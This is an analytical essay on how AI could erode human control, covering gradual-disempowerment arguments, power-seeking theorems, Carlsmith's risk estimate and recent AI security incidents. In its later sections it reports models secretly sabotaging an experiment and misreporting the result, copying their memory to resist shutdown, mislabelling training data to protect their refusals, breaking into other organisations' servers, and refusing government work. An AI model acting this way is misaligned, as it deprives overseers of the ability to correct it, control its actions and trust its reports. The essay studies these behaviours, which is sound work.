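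When the negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and he formalized the designation on 3 March 2026. The label lets the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, a federal court in California ruled for the company, finding that the Pentagon had misused one of the laws and unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

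On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) sets out the reasoning. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during a mission. It also held that the law did not require bad intent by the company, but the dissenting judge disagreed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery.

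The Pentagon's position has some democratic appeal, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's managers. An army also can't easily fight with tools whose maker may object in the middle of an operation. But 17 former national-security officials told the court in October that the ruling would let governments punish any company that fell out of favour and would discourage developers from setting any safeguards. A developer's refusal can check a government, somewhat as a conscientious official's can, but the check is weak if the government can buy a similar system from someone else.

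Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider the September ruling. The government urged the judges on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As long as that ruling stands, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from work its contractors do for it, regardless of what the California court decided about the other law.

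## Whether the losses would reinforce each other and whether people would stop them

People often use one kind of influence to repair damage to another. Workers whose wages fall can vote for a party that will tax their employers, and citizens whose government ignores them can go on strike. A society can therefore survive the loss of one kind of influence. The argument that AI could gradually disempower people depends on them losing several kinds together, and on nobody stopping the process.

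### How one loss could cause another

Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in the economy, politics and culture to reinforce each other. For example, a company that has replaced its staff with AI has more money for lobbying, which could win it laws that make further automation cheaper. It could also pay for AI-written news that presents automation as natural, so that fewer voters object to those laws.

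How far this would go depends on how strong the links are. Suppose automation directly costs people 10 points of economic influence on an invented scale of 100, and every point they lose leads, by way of politics and culture, to $k$ further points of economic loss. As long as $k$ is between −1 and 1, the total loss is

$$10\,(1 + k + k^2 + \dots) = \frac{10}{1-k}.$$

If $k$ is 0.2, people lose 12.5 points. If it is 0.8, they lose 50, and if it is 1 or more, the losses continue until nothing is left. But $k$ could be negative, because losing jobs might provoke voters into winning some influence back. If it is −0.5, people lose only 6.7 points. Kulveit and colleagues in effect argue that $k$ is large and positive, but they don't estimate it.

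In the discussion under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued that tight links between culture and the economy could easily make both go wrong. Davidson asked in reply why the economy, culture and the state, which start out good, would not instead help keep one another good. For example, rich citizens can fund parties that protect their wealth. Both are right that links can work in either direction. Automation provides the initial push toward disempowerment, so the disagreement is about whether people's remaining wealth and votes would be enough to counter it.

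Redistribution is the obvious way to push back, but it would make people depend more on the government's willingness to keep paying. This is an example of burden shifting, which means relieving one system by relying more heavily on another. Suppose a family earns £36,000 in wages and receives £4,000 in benefits. If the government cuts benefits by a tenth, the family loses £400, or 1% of its income. After automation, the same family might receive £44,000, all of it from the state. It would be richer than before, but a cut of a tenth would now take away £4,400, or 10% of its income.

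Davidson suggests that the state could instead give everyone capital, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. Their income would then not depend on the state deciding each year to pay them. They would still need the state to protect their property, but a government would probably find it harder to seize everyone's shares than to let a benefit lose value through inflation.

A similar loop could form inside a single government office. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes AI systems that direct resources to whatever attracts the most attention. Careful human deliberation then looks slow and expensive, so officials delegate more. Their skills fade, and eventually nobody can contest what the systems do. This last step is the weakest, because people outside the office could still contest the systems unless they had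 lost their skills too. Australia's Robodebt scheme removed the officials who might have caught its errors, but lawyers and judges outside the agency could still catch them.

### A game between two firms

Competition could keep these loops going even if every manager disliked the result. Suppose two insurance companies use AI to settle claims, and each employs people to check the AI's decisions. A company that stops checking raises its profit by 3 and reduces its rival's by 7. The rival loses 3 because customers leave for the cheaper company, and 4 because mistakes by unsupervised systems damage the whole market. In the table, the first number is company A's profit and the second is company B's.

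| | B keeps human oversight | B removes it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human oversight** | 10, 10 | 3, 13 |
| **A removes it** | 13, 3 | 6, 6 |

Company A earns 3 more by removing oversight, whatever company B does. B faces the same choice, so both remove it and earn 6 each, although each would earn 10 if both kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to keep oversight doesn't help, since each company still gains by breaking the promise.

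An enforceable rule would deter companies from removing oversight if the expected penalty were more than 3. If inspectors catch only one violation in five, the fine must be more than 15. Liability, which makes a company pay for harm it causes others, could also work, but only for harm that victims can prove. A court would not compensate B for customers who left for a cheaper rival. If A had to pay for the full 4 of market damage, removing oversight would cost it more than it gained. If victims recovered only half, A would pay 2 and still profit from removing oversight.

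The companies might also cooperate without a regulator if they meet repeatedly. Suppose each keeps oversight until the other removes it, and then removes its own for good. A company that cheats gains 3 once and loses 4 in every later round. If it values a pound of next round's profit at $\delta$ pounds today, it does better to keep oversight when

$$\frac{4\delta}{1-\delta} \ge 3, \quad \text{that is, when } \delta \ge \tfrac{3}{7} \approx 0.43.$$

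Few companies discount next year's profit by more than half, so that condition looks easy to meet. But the companies must also be able to detect each other's cheating, and a company that expects to drive its rival out of business need not fear retaliation later. The size of the group matters too. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, recalls the economist Mancur Olson's argument that members of a large group have more reason to leave the effort to others.

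There is no dilemma if a company bears enough of the cost of its own AI's mistakes. If removing oversight saved a company 3 but led to errors that cost it 5, the company would keep its checkers out of self-interest. The payoffs in the table are invented, and real ones probably vary widely between industries.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) derives a similar dilemma from the spending of laid-off workers. Suppose there are two equal companies, and replacing a worker saves the employer 3 but costs each company 2 in lost spending. A company that replaces a worker gains 1, but if both do so, each saves 3 and loses 4. In the paper's model, voluntary agreements fail because each company gains by automating whatever the others do. A tax equal to the loss that falls on other companies, which is 2 in this example, solves the problem. The trap would be weaker if the owners spent their extra profits as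 readily as workers spend wages.

Hila applies the same reasoning to individuals who use AI. People who care most about speed tend to come to accept its answers by default, because checking takes effort and mistakes are hard to notice in fluent answers. This may suit each of them, but if nearly everyone does it, the quality of their shared information declines. Hila expects professional norms and institutional rules to help, since they make individuals commit to checking.

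### The production web

The two insurers still sell to people, which gives them some reason to treat people well. In Critch and Russell's story of the production web, that reason disappears. At first, "management assistant" software recommends profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff without them, and one company develops a version that can write software, including upgrades to the management assistant. Life improves in almost every country, and many displaced workers get enough severance pay to retire.

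In Critch and Russell's story, automated companies then begin to trade mostly with one another. Their AI systems pursue a mix of profit, size, market share and status that they learned by imitating business leaders. Auditors learn little because the companies leave no records that people can read, and even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic supplies and cannot shut them down. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. In the best ending, people stop them and endure decades of economic disruption.

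Critch and Russell present this as fiction, and the middle of the story is the hardest part to believe, because the companies have boards, and presumably shareholders, who could sell the machines or order them to stop while they still worked for people. Critch and Russell answer that people could not agree on when to act. They compare the web to the oil industry, which people built and now find hard to regulate. They also cite a more encouraging precedent, the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms from many companies together wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People intervened and reversed the damage because they still understood the market and had the authority to correct it.

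### Davidson's objection

Davidson doubts that anything like this could happen to *everyone* if AI systems did what the people in charge of them wanted. The leaders of the main states and AI companies would still have wealth and formal authority. They could ask a truthful AI adviser where their policies were leading, and it would warn them that they were about to lose control. He thinks only a few dozen people would have to cooperate, and that they would deal with one another repeatedly, like the patient companies in the game. In the worst case he imagines, they shelter in bunkers while their AI systems compete, then take control of whatever those systems have won.

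Davidson concludes that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. He finds it quite believable that markets could leave most people without influence even if no one set out to seize power, but he argues that the process would stop before it reached the people at the top.

He also thinks people could wait and deal with the problem as it appeared, with help from AI systems. A world of only slightly misaligned AI might not last long, because systems good enough to do honest alignment research would probably improve alignment quickly. If they sabotaged that research instead, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover.

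This advice suits a society that is running out of food better than one that is getting richer while its citizens' votes matter less. Starving people know they have a problem and have every reason to act, but comfortable people may not notice one until they can no longer do anything about it. Davidson partly accepts this, since he finds it more plausible that AI advisers would fail to warn people about a much worse future than that they would fail to warn people that they were going to die.

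### Whom the AI would serve

Kulveit replied that Davidson's conclusion depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that an AI system carries out the wishes of humanity as a whole, gradual disempowerment does require misalignment. But people usually mean that the system does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between the developer's wishes reasonably well. Kulveit argues that systems could be aligned in this sense and still leave nobody in control, because the systems running institutions would serve those institutions.

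If a government's AI systems are loyal to the state as a whole, ministers may end up approving whatever the systems draft. If they are loyal to the president personally, the country has moved from a republic towards a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both officials and citizens to resist that. He regards even today's leaders as partly servants of the organisations they lead.

Davidson asked why the ministers wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' goals, and why a system loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people. The first question is a good one. A tax office shouldn't obey a minister's private wishes, so some loyalty to institutions is desirable, and it is safe as long as people can change the institution. Kulveit needs to explain why they would lose that ability. One possibility is that each minister has too little time and understanding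 to challenge the system, and expects to leave office before the damage appears. But such ministers would probably still have some power, and a determined successor might reverse the damage.

David Duvenaud, another of the paper's authors, questioned whether ownership would ensure that AI systems serve people's interests. People already produce clickbait for money, and he expects them to own shares in companies whose AI systems produce it more effectively. Those systems would follow their owners' instructions perfectly while making the culture worse for everyone, including the owners.

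Krueger's main reply was that elites may fail to coordinate even if they understand the danger. A ruler might accept a bargain in which he is rich and powerful for a hundred years and his AI then takes over. Others, including those who care about what happens later, would have to accept similar bargains to keep up with him. Even if all the rulers want a truce, they must agree on how to divide its benefits, and there may be no division they all consider fair.

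Davidson himself had listed reasons why coordination might fail. There might be 20 leading companies and hundreds of people whose agreement mattered. Countries might also be unable to check each other's AI systems. An inspector's AI would need to see a foreign system's code and training data to verify that the system would keep a promise. But the foreign government could not verify the inspector's AI beforehand either, and would suspect it of spying.

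He also tried to make the argument work assuming alignment is solved. In that case, companies know how to build truthful AI but sell flattering AI because customers like it more, and eventually the companies' own leaders hear no warnings either. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought employees would want the truth and could run honest systems internally. Another participant asked why political leaders so often listen to bad advisers now, when good advice is already available on many subjects and they ignore a lot of it.

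By the end of the exchange, much of the disagreement between Krueger and Davidson was about terminology. Krueger expects safe AI to perform so much worse that competitors will choose less safe systems, even if someone knows how to build safe ones. Davidson describes this as competitive pressure to hand power to misaligned AI, and he accepts that it could happen. They still disagree about how likely it is. Davidson doesn't see why people would be unable to take back control from systems that don't seek power, while Krueger worries that some people will deliberately build systems that do.

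### How kings lost power

Kulveit illustrated the gap between formal and real power with Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its predecessors collected customs for the king from about the 13th century, when the king had a large say in the rates and could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he no longer decides the rates or how the money is spent. In Kulveit's view, people could likewise remain the nominal owners and rulers of a world that AI systems ran.

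A commenter under Davidson's notes objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and Louis XVI was executed in France. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully because they had seen what happened to those who resisted. The commenter thought this history looked more like AI systems violently seizing some countries and the rest surrendering.

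The same commenter saw a better parallel in culture. The best writers were mostly commoners, and aristocrats who read them for pleasure sometimes came to agree that the people should have more power. But few writers on the king's side were as witty as Voltaire. With AI, people who wanted to keep human control might produce equally entertaining work with only 1% of the total funding.

Another commenter pointed out that medieval kings were never as powerful as their titles suggested. They depended on nobles, who tolerated a king partly because his court settled their disputes, and who could remove him if he became too unpopular. Charles I had a similar weakness. He ruled without Parliament for eleven years, but had to recall it in 1640 to raise money for a war with the Scots.

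This history gives Kulveit a stronger argument than the example of the tax authority does. Leaders who relied on AI for their revenue and armies would be at least as dependent as Charles was. But Parliament used his dependence against him because its members wanted power and were willing to fight for it. AI systems that never sought power would not do the same, so this history is better evidence about AI takeover, or about ambitious people who control AI, than about a gradual loss of human power in which nobody seeks to rule.

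### Would people resist?

Davidson expects leaders to stop the process, but the public might stop it first. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises Kulveit and colleagues, along with Kasirzadeh, for describing feedback that worsens the losses and leaving out feedback that would slow or reverse them. In the earlier formula, this means they assume that $k$ is positive. Jedlička thinks they treat the public as onlookers, when people who feel threatened tend to organise.

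Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be good at organising. He expects the outcome to differ between China, the European Union and the United States because their institutions are so different. People might also react before the technology arrives. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social change that is caused by the expectation of very advanced AI and then redirects AI development. If many people believed that AI would disempower humans, their reaction could prevent it.

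Jedlička is right that an account of society that leaves out opposition is incomplete, but his paper is less helpful on whether opposition would succeed. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he leaves it to later research to specify when each mechanism would be decisive. The screenwriters had leverage because studios needed their scripts. If studios no longer needed writers, a strike would give writers no leverage, which is the kind of loss Kulveit and colleagues fear. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, while employers and governments still depend on the people resisting.

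Conflict could also speed up the process. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" who would defend AI's expansion because their jobs and investments depend on it, and he warns that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. He allows that society might follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupts it. His critique is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth and worldwide, but a weaker reason to expect that people would keep control.

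### Would markets punish misaligned AI?

Markets could also discourage misaligned AI, since a company loses money when its AI pursues something other than the company's business. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, models companies that give an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent uses some of it for useful work and diverts the rest to an unauthorised task, such as getting a high score on a test without solving the underlying problem. It values both the company's profit and this score.

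The agent diverts capacity until another unit is worth as much to it in either use:

$$m\,\Pi_a = \frac{\psi}{b_0 + b}.$$

On the left, $\Pi_a$ is the extra profit from one more unit of useful computing, and $m$ is the share of profit that people expect to keep after allowing for a possible disaster. The right side is the extra score from diverting one more unit when the agent already diverts $b$. The constants $\psi$ and $b_0$ determine how much the agent values the score.

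Prices discourage diversion in this model. When agents do less useful work, companies want fewer employees to work alongside them, so wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful computing more profitable, which raises $\Pi_a$ and gives the agents a reason to return to useful work.

The possibility of a shared disaster weakens this discipline. Pinter assumes that the agents' total diversion raises the probability $q$ of an event after which people keep only a fraction $\rho$ of their income, so that $m = 1 - q + \rho q$. If $\rho$ is 0.5 and $q$ rises from 10% to 60%, $m$ falls from 0.95 to 0.70. Useful work is then worth about a quarter less to the agent, while the score is worth as much as before. The same economy can end up with little diversion and low risk, or with a lot of diversion and high risk.

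Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values to choose between these outcomes. Their central answers imply a single outcome with relatively little diversion, but their adverse scenarios can imply much larger losses. Pinter treats the exercise as exploratory, and the values are only AI systems' guesses about AI systems.

In the model, checking AI can be less effective than it looks. If every company spends more on checking, agents do more useful work, wages rise, and useful work becomes less profitable, which partly undoes the improvement. But people can be better off if all the companies together move a little of their spending from AI capacity to checking, because this reduces diversion and the risk of a disaster without reducing useful production.

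Two assumptions limit how reassuring the model is about gradual disempowerment. The first is that the agents don't use diverted capacity to gain further influence, so the basic model measures waste and shared risk more than loss of control. The second is that AI needs human workers alongside it. The more completely AI replaced them, the less a fall in wages would do to bring a misaligned system back to useful work.

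## How AI systems themselves could take control

Unlike most of the mechanisms described so far, an AI takeover requires AI systems that don't do what their owners ask. The main argument for expecting one starts from the fact that power helps with almost any goal, and it does not depend on AI being conscious or hostile.

### Why different goals could lead to the same behaviour

Suppose a company gives an AI agent the job of keeping its warehouses stocked for the next ten years. The agent can't do this if someone switches it off or gives it a different goal. Money, computing power and influence over suppliers would all help. Much the same would be true if its job were to prove theorems or plant trees. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same means, such as survival, keeping their goals, improving their abilities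 and acquiring resources.

He combined it with the claim that intelligence doesn't determine goals. A very capable system could therefore pursue something nobody wants and still have a reason to take resources people need.

The argument is much weaker for short tasks. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would only delay the delivery. The worrying goals are those that take years to achieve or have no natural end.

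*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) explains that an AI system that needed power for its goal would work against the people trying to stop it, and might be better at planning than they are. This would make it different from other technological dangers such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

Developers don't intend to build AI systems that take control, but training can produce goals they didn't intend. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes two ways this has happened in simple systems. In the first, developers chose the wrong reward. They rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In the second, the reward was reasonable, but the agent learned a goal that matched it only in the training environment. The agent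 had learned to open chests with keys, but when it entered a place with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of the argument. It models an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a numerical reward in each. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing moves that collects as much reward as possible.

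Suppose a robot stands in front of two doors. The left door switches it off permanently. The right door leads to a hallway with three rooms, and the robot can stay forever in whichever room it chooses. Being off has a reward too, which could be high or low. If we know nothing about the robot's goal, we might draw the four rewards independently from the same distribution. A patient robot cares almost entirely about where it ends up, so it should go right unless being off has the highest reward. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward, so

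$$P(\text{right is best}) = \frac{3}{4}.$$

With $n$ rooms instead of three, the probability is $n/(n+1)$, or 99% with 99 rooms. This result depends on the robot being patient. A robot that cared only about the next moment would compare being off with being in the hallway, and each would be better half the time.

The theorem also holds without random draws. Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Being off gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the highest reward falls in a larger set of final outcomes in at least as many assignments as in a smaller set, whatever the rewards are. The main condition is that the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, as three rooms contain a copy of a single place to stay.

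"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measures it as the best result an agent can get for each goal, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state gets 0.5 on average. An agent that can choose between two states averages about 0.67, because it can take the higher reward.

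The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man. A player who dies immediately can reach only one final outcome, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands. Most ways of assigning rewards to those outcomes therefore favour staying alive, even though most of these reward schemes look nothing like the game's real scoring.

Turner and colleagues proved this only for optimal policies in finite environments, and real systems are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing a setting can redirect the system towards different outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies it to trained systems, but only insofar as they optimise the reward used in training, which the agent that collected keys did not do.

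### What this shows about trained systems

Thorstad's first objection is that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, which an agent can do without taking control of anything else. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet formally understand when or why this would disempower anyone.

Wanting some power is also very different from wanting to rule everyone, which hardly anyone wants to do. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone who uses the theorem to argue that AI systems would take over has to show that they would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and would care too little about the consequences to stop.

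Thorstad also questions whether counting outcomes is a good way to predict behaviour. Suppose engineers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a set of harmless states, each something like counting sheep, that the robot can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and the hallway still has three rooms, nine of the twelve final outcomes are in Dreamland. By the earlier reasoning, Dreamland is best three times in four.

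If real AI systems tended to choose whichever option led to more outcomes, engineers could make them safe by offering them Dreamland, with its nine ways of counting sheep. If a capable system would treat those nine outcomes as much the same, the number of outcomes is a poor guide to what it will do, even when one of the outcomes is shutdown. A defender of the theorem could reply that outcomes in the outside world differ in ways that matter for most goals. That is probably true, but it is a claim about which goals AI systems are likely to have, and the theorem doesn't establish it.

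His last objection is that a system pursues its own goals, not rearrangements of them. If training gives a robot a goal that ranks being off highest, the robot will go left, even though 18 assignments favour going right. Those assignments matter only if training is somewhat like a random draw that could easily have given the robot one of them. Turner and colleagues agree that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but warn that rewards that don't encourage dangerous power-seeking may be hard to find.

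Gallow grants the random draw and still finds much less convergence than Bostrom did. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are random. In any one-off choice between two actions with different expected consequences, her desires are equally likely to favour either. His result differs from that of the two-door example partly because Sia can care about any difference between courses of action, including how she spends her time. For example, if she wants to calculate the digits of $\pi$, she may not want to stop calculating to seize more computers.

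Gallow does find that Sia is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, or give her more choices later. This last bias gives the robot some reason to choose the right door. But having more choices isn't the same as having more resources, and keeping a disruptive agent alive might leave more to chance than shutting it down. The biases can also be small. In one example with three possible actions, Sia chooses the one that leaves least to chance about 38% of the time and the others about 33% and 29%. Gallow concludes that such biases at best weakly support the view that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* also disputes the bias towards preserving goals, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

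Modern language models also differ from the agents in these examples because they have learned a lot about what people value. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He takes this as evidence that such systems are less likely to misunderstand their instructions disastrously. However, a model that describes the right action in conversation may not take it when it has tools and a task to finish, so its behaviour as an agent is better evidence.

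### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, divided the argument for an AI takeover by 2070 into six premises. The premises concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand reasonably well what they could achieve by gaining power over people, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy and persuasion. He estimated the probability of each premise, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

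| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Building systems that never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
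| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith described this figure as subjective and highly unstable, and in May 2022 he said his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

Multiplying the probabilities makes the result very sensitive to small changes in them. If each of the first five were ten percentage points higher, the product would be about 12%. If each were ten points lower, it would be under 2%. Few people can say whether they are 40% or 50% confident in a claim about the next half-century, so Carlsmith's figures could support quite different conclusions.

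Another criticism is that dividing an event into many steps can make it look unlikely, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has called the "multiple-stage fallacy". Someone who lists ten supposedly necessary steps and gives each an 80% chance will arrive at 11%, even if some of the steps aren't necessary or nearly always happen together. People may also forget to assume, when estimating each step, that the earlier ones have happened. For example, if AI systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, we would have learned that they were harder to control than many people expected, which should make further failures seem more likely. But governments would have learned this too, and might respond forcefully. Carlsmith recognised the danger of reasoning in steps and added an appendix to help readers avoid some of the mistakes.

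Carlsmith's 5% estimate also covers only one pathway, so it is not the total chance that people lose control of their societies. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying factors such as capability, autonomy and access in a single formula for every kind of AI risk, because different pathways depend on different factors. For example, people who control obedient AI could stage a coup even if Carlsmith's third premise were false.

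### From seeking power to keeping it

The fifth premise is difficult to assess because an AI system that tries to gain power may fail. Carlsmith notes that outperforming the best individual people isn't the same as outperforming whole organisations with good technology of their own, including other AI systems. A misaligned system might need computing power, money, human help and secrecy, and some of these are hard to get unnoticed. Building new computer chips, for example, takes factories that cost billions of dollars.

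He also expects early failures to provoke a response. Companies could recall products, and governments could pass laws or agree on international limits. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors, and most countries have avoided human cloning for ethical reasons, though it might be technically possible.

These corrections could fail if AI improved so quickly that people had no time to learn from earlier failures. Safe systems might also cost more or perform worse, which would put cautious companies at a disadvantage. Or, as Christiano also warned, misaligned systems might behave well until people could no longer stop them. Carlsmith considers a compromise in which people share power with systems they can't remove, but he doubts it would be stable, because the systems would still have reasons to seek more power.

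The gradual replacement of human workers would make an AI takeover easier. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned system could control automated factories, laboratories and weapons more easily than ones that need people. A system that seized a staffed factory would have to pay, persuade or threaten the workers. It would not need their cooperation if the economy and the army already ran without people.

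### The breaches of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*, OpenAI blamed a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model still in internal testing. OpenAI called the attack a "significant security incident".

Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model had broken into three other organisations during testing. In early August, Meta reported that one of its models had similarly got around another company's security. According to The Korea Times, some observers noted that people had disabled some safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. The newspaper says the episodes still seemed to reflect one of the biggest fears about AI, that systems as able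 as people could cause an irreversible catastrophe or subjugate humanity.

These were real attacks on organisations that had not agreed to them, so they are stronger evidence than any thought experiment that AI agents can go beyond what their developers authorised. They are weaker evidence that AI systems seek power, because the breaches happened during testing and the models may have broken in only because it helped with their tasks. Breaking in for that reason would still be seriously wrong, but it probably wouldn't be an attempt to take control.

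However, the power-seeking argument does not require AI to value power for its own sake. In the warehouse example, the agent gathers resources because they help it keep the shelves full. If OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers because doing so could help them with a test, their behaviour fits the argument on a small scale. To tell whether an agent is only pursuing its task or seeking lasting control, investigators would have to check whether it kept access it no longer needed, tried to gain more than the task required, or resisted attempts to stop it. Even an agent that did none of these things in a short test might behave differently if its task lasted for years.

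### Misconduct in simulated workplaces

Simulations let researchers look for this behaviour without harming anyone. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models from several companies in fictional workplaces and deliberately searched for serious misconduct. An AI auditor played the other characters, and another AI model classified the results. The table covers three of their scenarios, each run 20 times per model.

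| Scenario | Misconduct they counted | Runs in which it happened |
|---|---|---|
| A research agent has objected to an experiment, but its managers go ahead | Secretly changing the experiment | Gemini 3.1 Pro 11, Kimi K2.6 1, ten other models 0 |
| A company founder hides a payment from investors | Altering company records to hide evidence | From 0 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 20 for DeepSeek V4 |
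| An AI company publishes a misleading safety claim | Sending confidential information outside the company | Claude Opus 4.7 3, six other models 1, six models 0 |

In the first scenario, a team planned to alter an AI model in a way that Gemini believed would remove its ability to withdraw consent. In one run, Gemini secretly made the alteration ineffective and reported that everything had gone well. It admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked direct questions. Many other models also intervened without permission, but nearly all told the team.

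The second scenario mostly tested whether the agent would help with wrongdoing. DeepSeek V4 did what the founder asked, so its behaviour is closer to misuse than to takeover. The results for GPT-5.5 show the limits of asking a model whether it knows right from wrong. In some runs it recognised the fraud and refused to continue, but it altered records in 13 of the 20. In other runs it warned investors from the founder's laptop without permission.

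A further experiment bears more directly on whether people can control AI, because companies increasingly use AI models to check other models. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction for ethical reasons, such as an order to help with mass surveillance. The correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time when told that the correct label would be used to train future models not to refuse. When told that the opposite label would be used this way, it was wrong only 17% of the time on the same transcripts. Adding an option to decline the task reduced the errors to about 4%.

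Mythos Preview seems to have been protecting behaviour that many people would admire. But if AI models mislabel evidence to influence what future models learn, developers lose some of their ability to correct them. Such mislabelling resembles the goal preservation that Bostrom predicted and Gallow partly confirmed, although the prompt did not specify whether the training would affect Mythos Preview itself or another Claude model. Lynch and colleagues warn that a research agent might sabotage training it objected to, and that an AI judge that shared the objection might not report the sabotage.

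The clearest example of avoiding shutdown comes from another simulation with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was instructed to accept a shutdown gracefully. When its operator began to shut it down, it copied its memory files to a public site and asked readers to make more copies. When the operator told it to remove the public copy, it secretly kept another. Lynch and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

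None of these results measures how often AI agents misbehave in real use. Lynch and colleagues looked for situations in which models would misbehave and refined them against particular models, so a low score may only mean that they hadn't found one that worked on that model. With only 20 runs, Gemini's 11 cases of secret sabotage are compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 74% in that scenario. In 12 of those runs, its output also mentioned that it might be in a test, so the sabotage may have been role-play. Recognising a test may also make a model behave better. When researchers suppressed an earlier Claude model's internal signs of recognising a test, its rate of blackmail in another simulation rose from 0% to about 7%.

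Lynch and colleagues mention one real incident that resembles their simulations. When a volunteer who helped maintain a widely used piece of software rejected an autonomous agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The agent went well beyond its task, but it was far from capable of disempowering anyone.

### How officials and companies judge the danger

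The most authoritative recent assessment is the International AI Safety Report 2026, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts. According to The Korea Times, it found that current systems showed early signs of some relevant abilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. It described the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk as "unusually ambiguous". The report came out in February, so it does not account for the July breaches.

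The breaches are a reason to revise part of that judgement, because they show that AI agents can break into real organisations. But to keep control, an agent would also have to hold on to computers and money while people tried to take them back, and a breach during a test is little evidence of whether it could.

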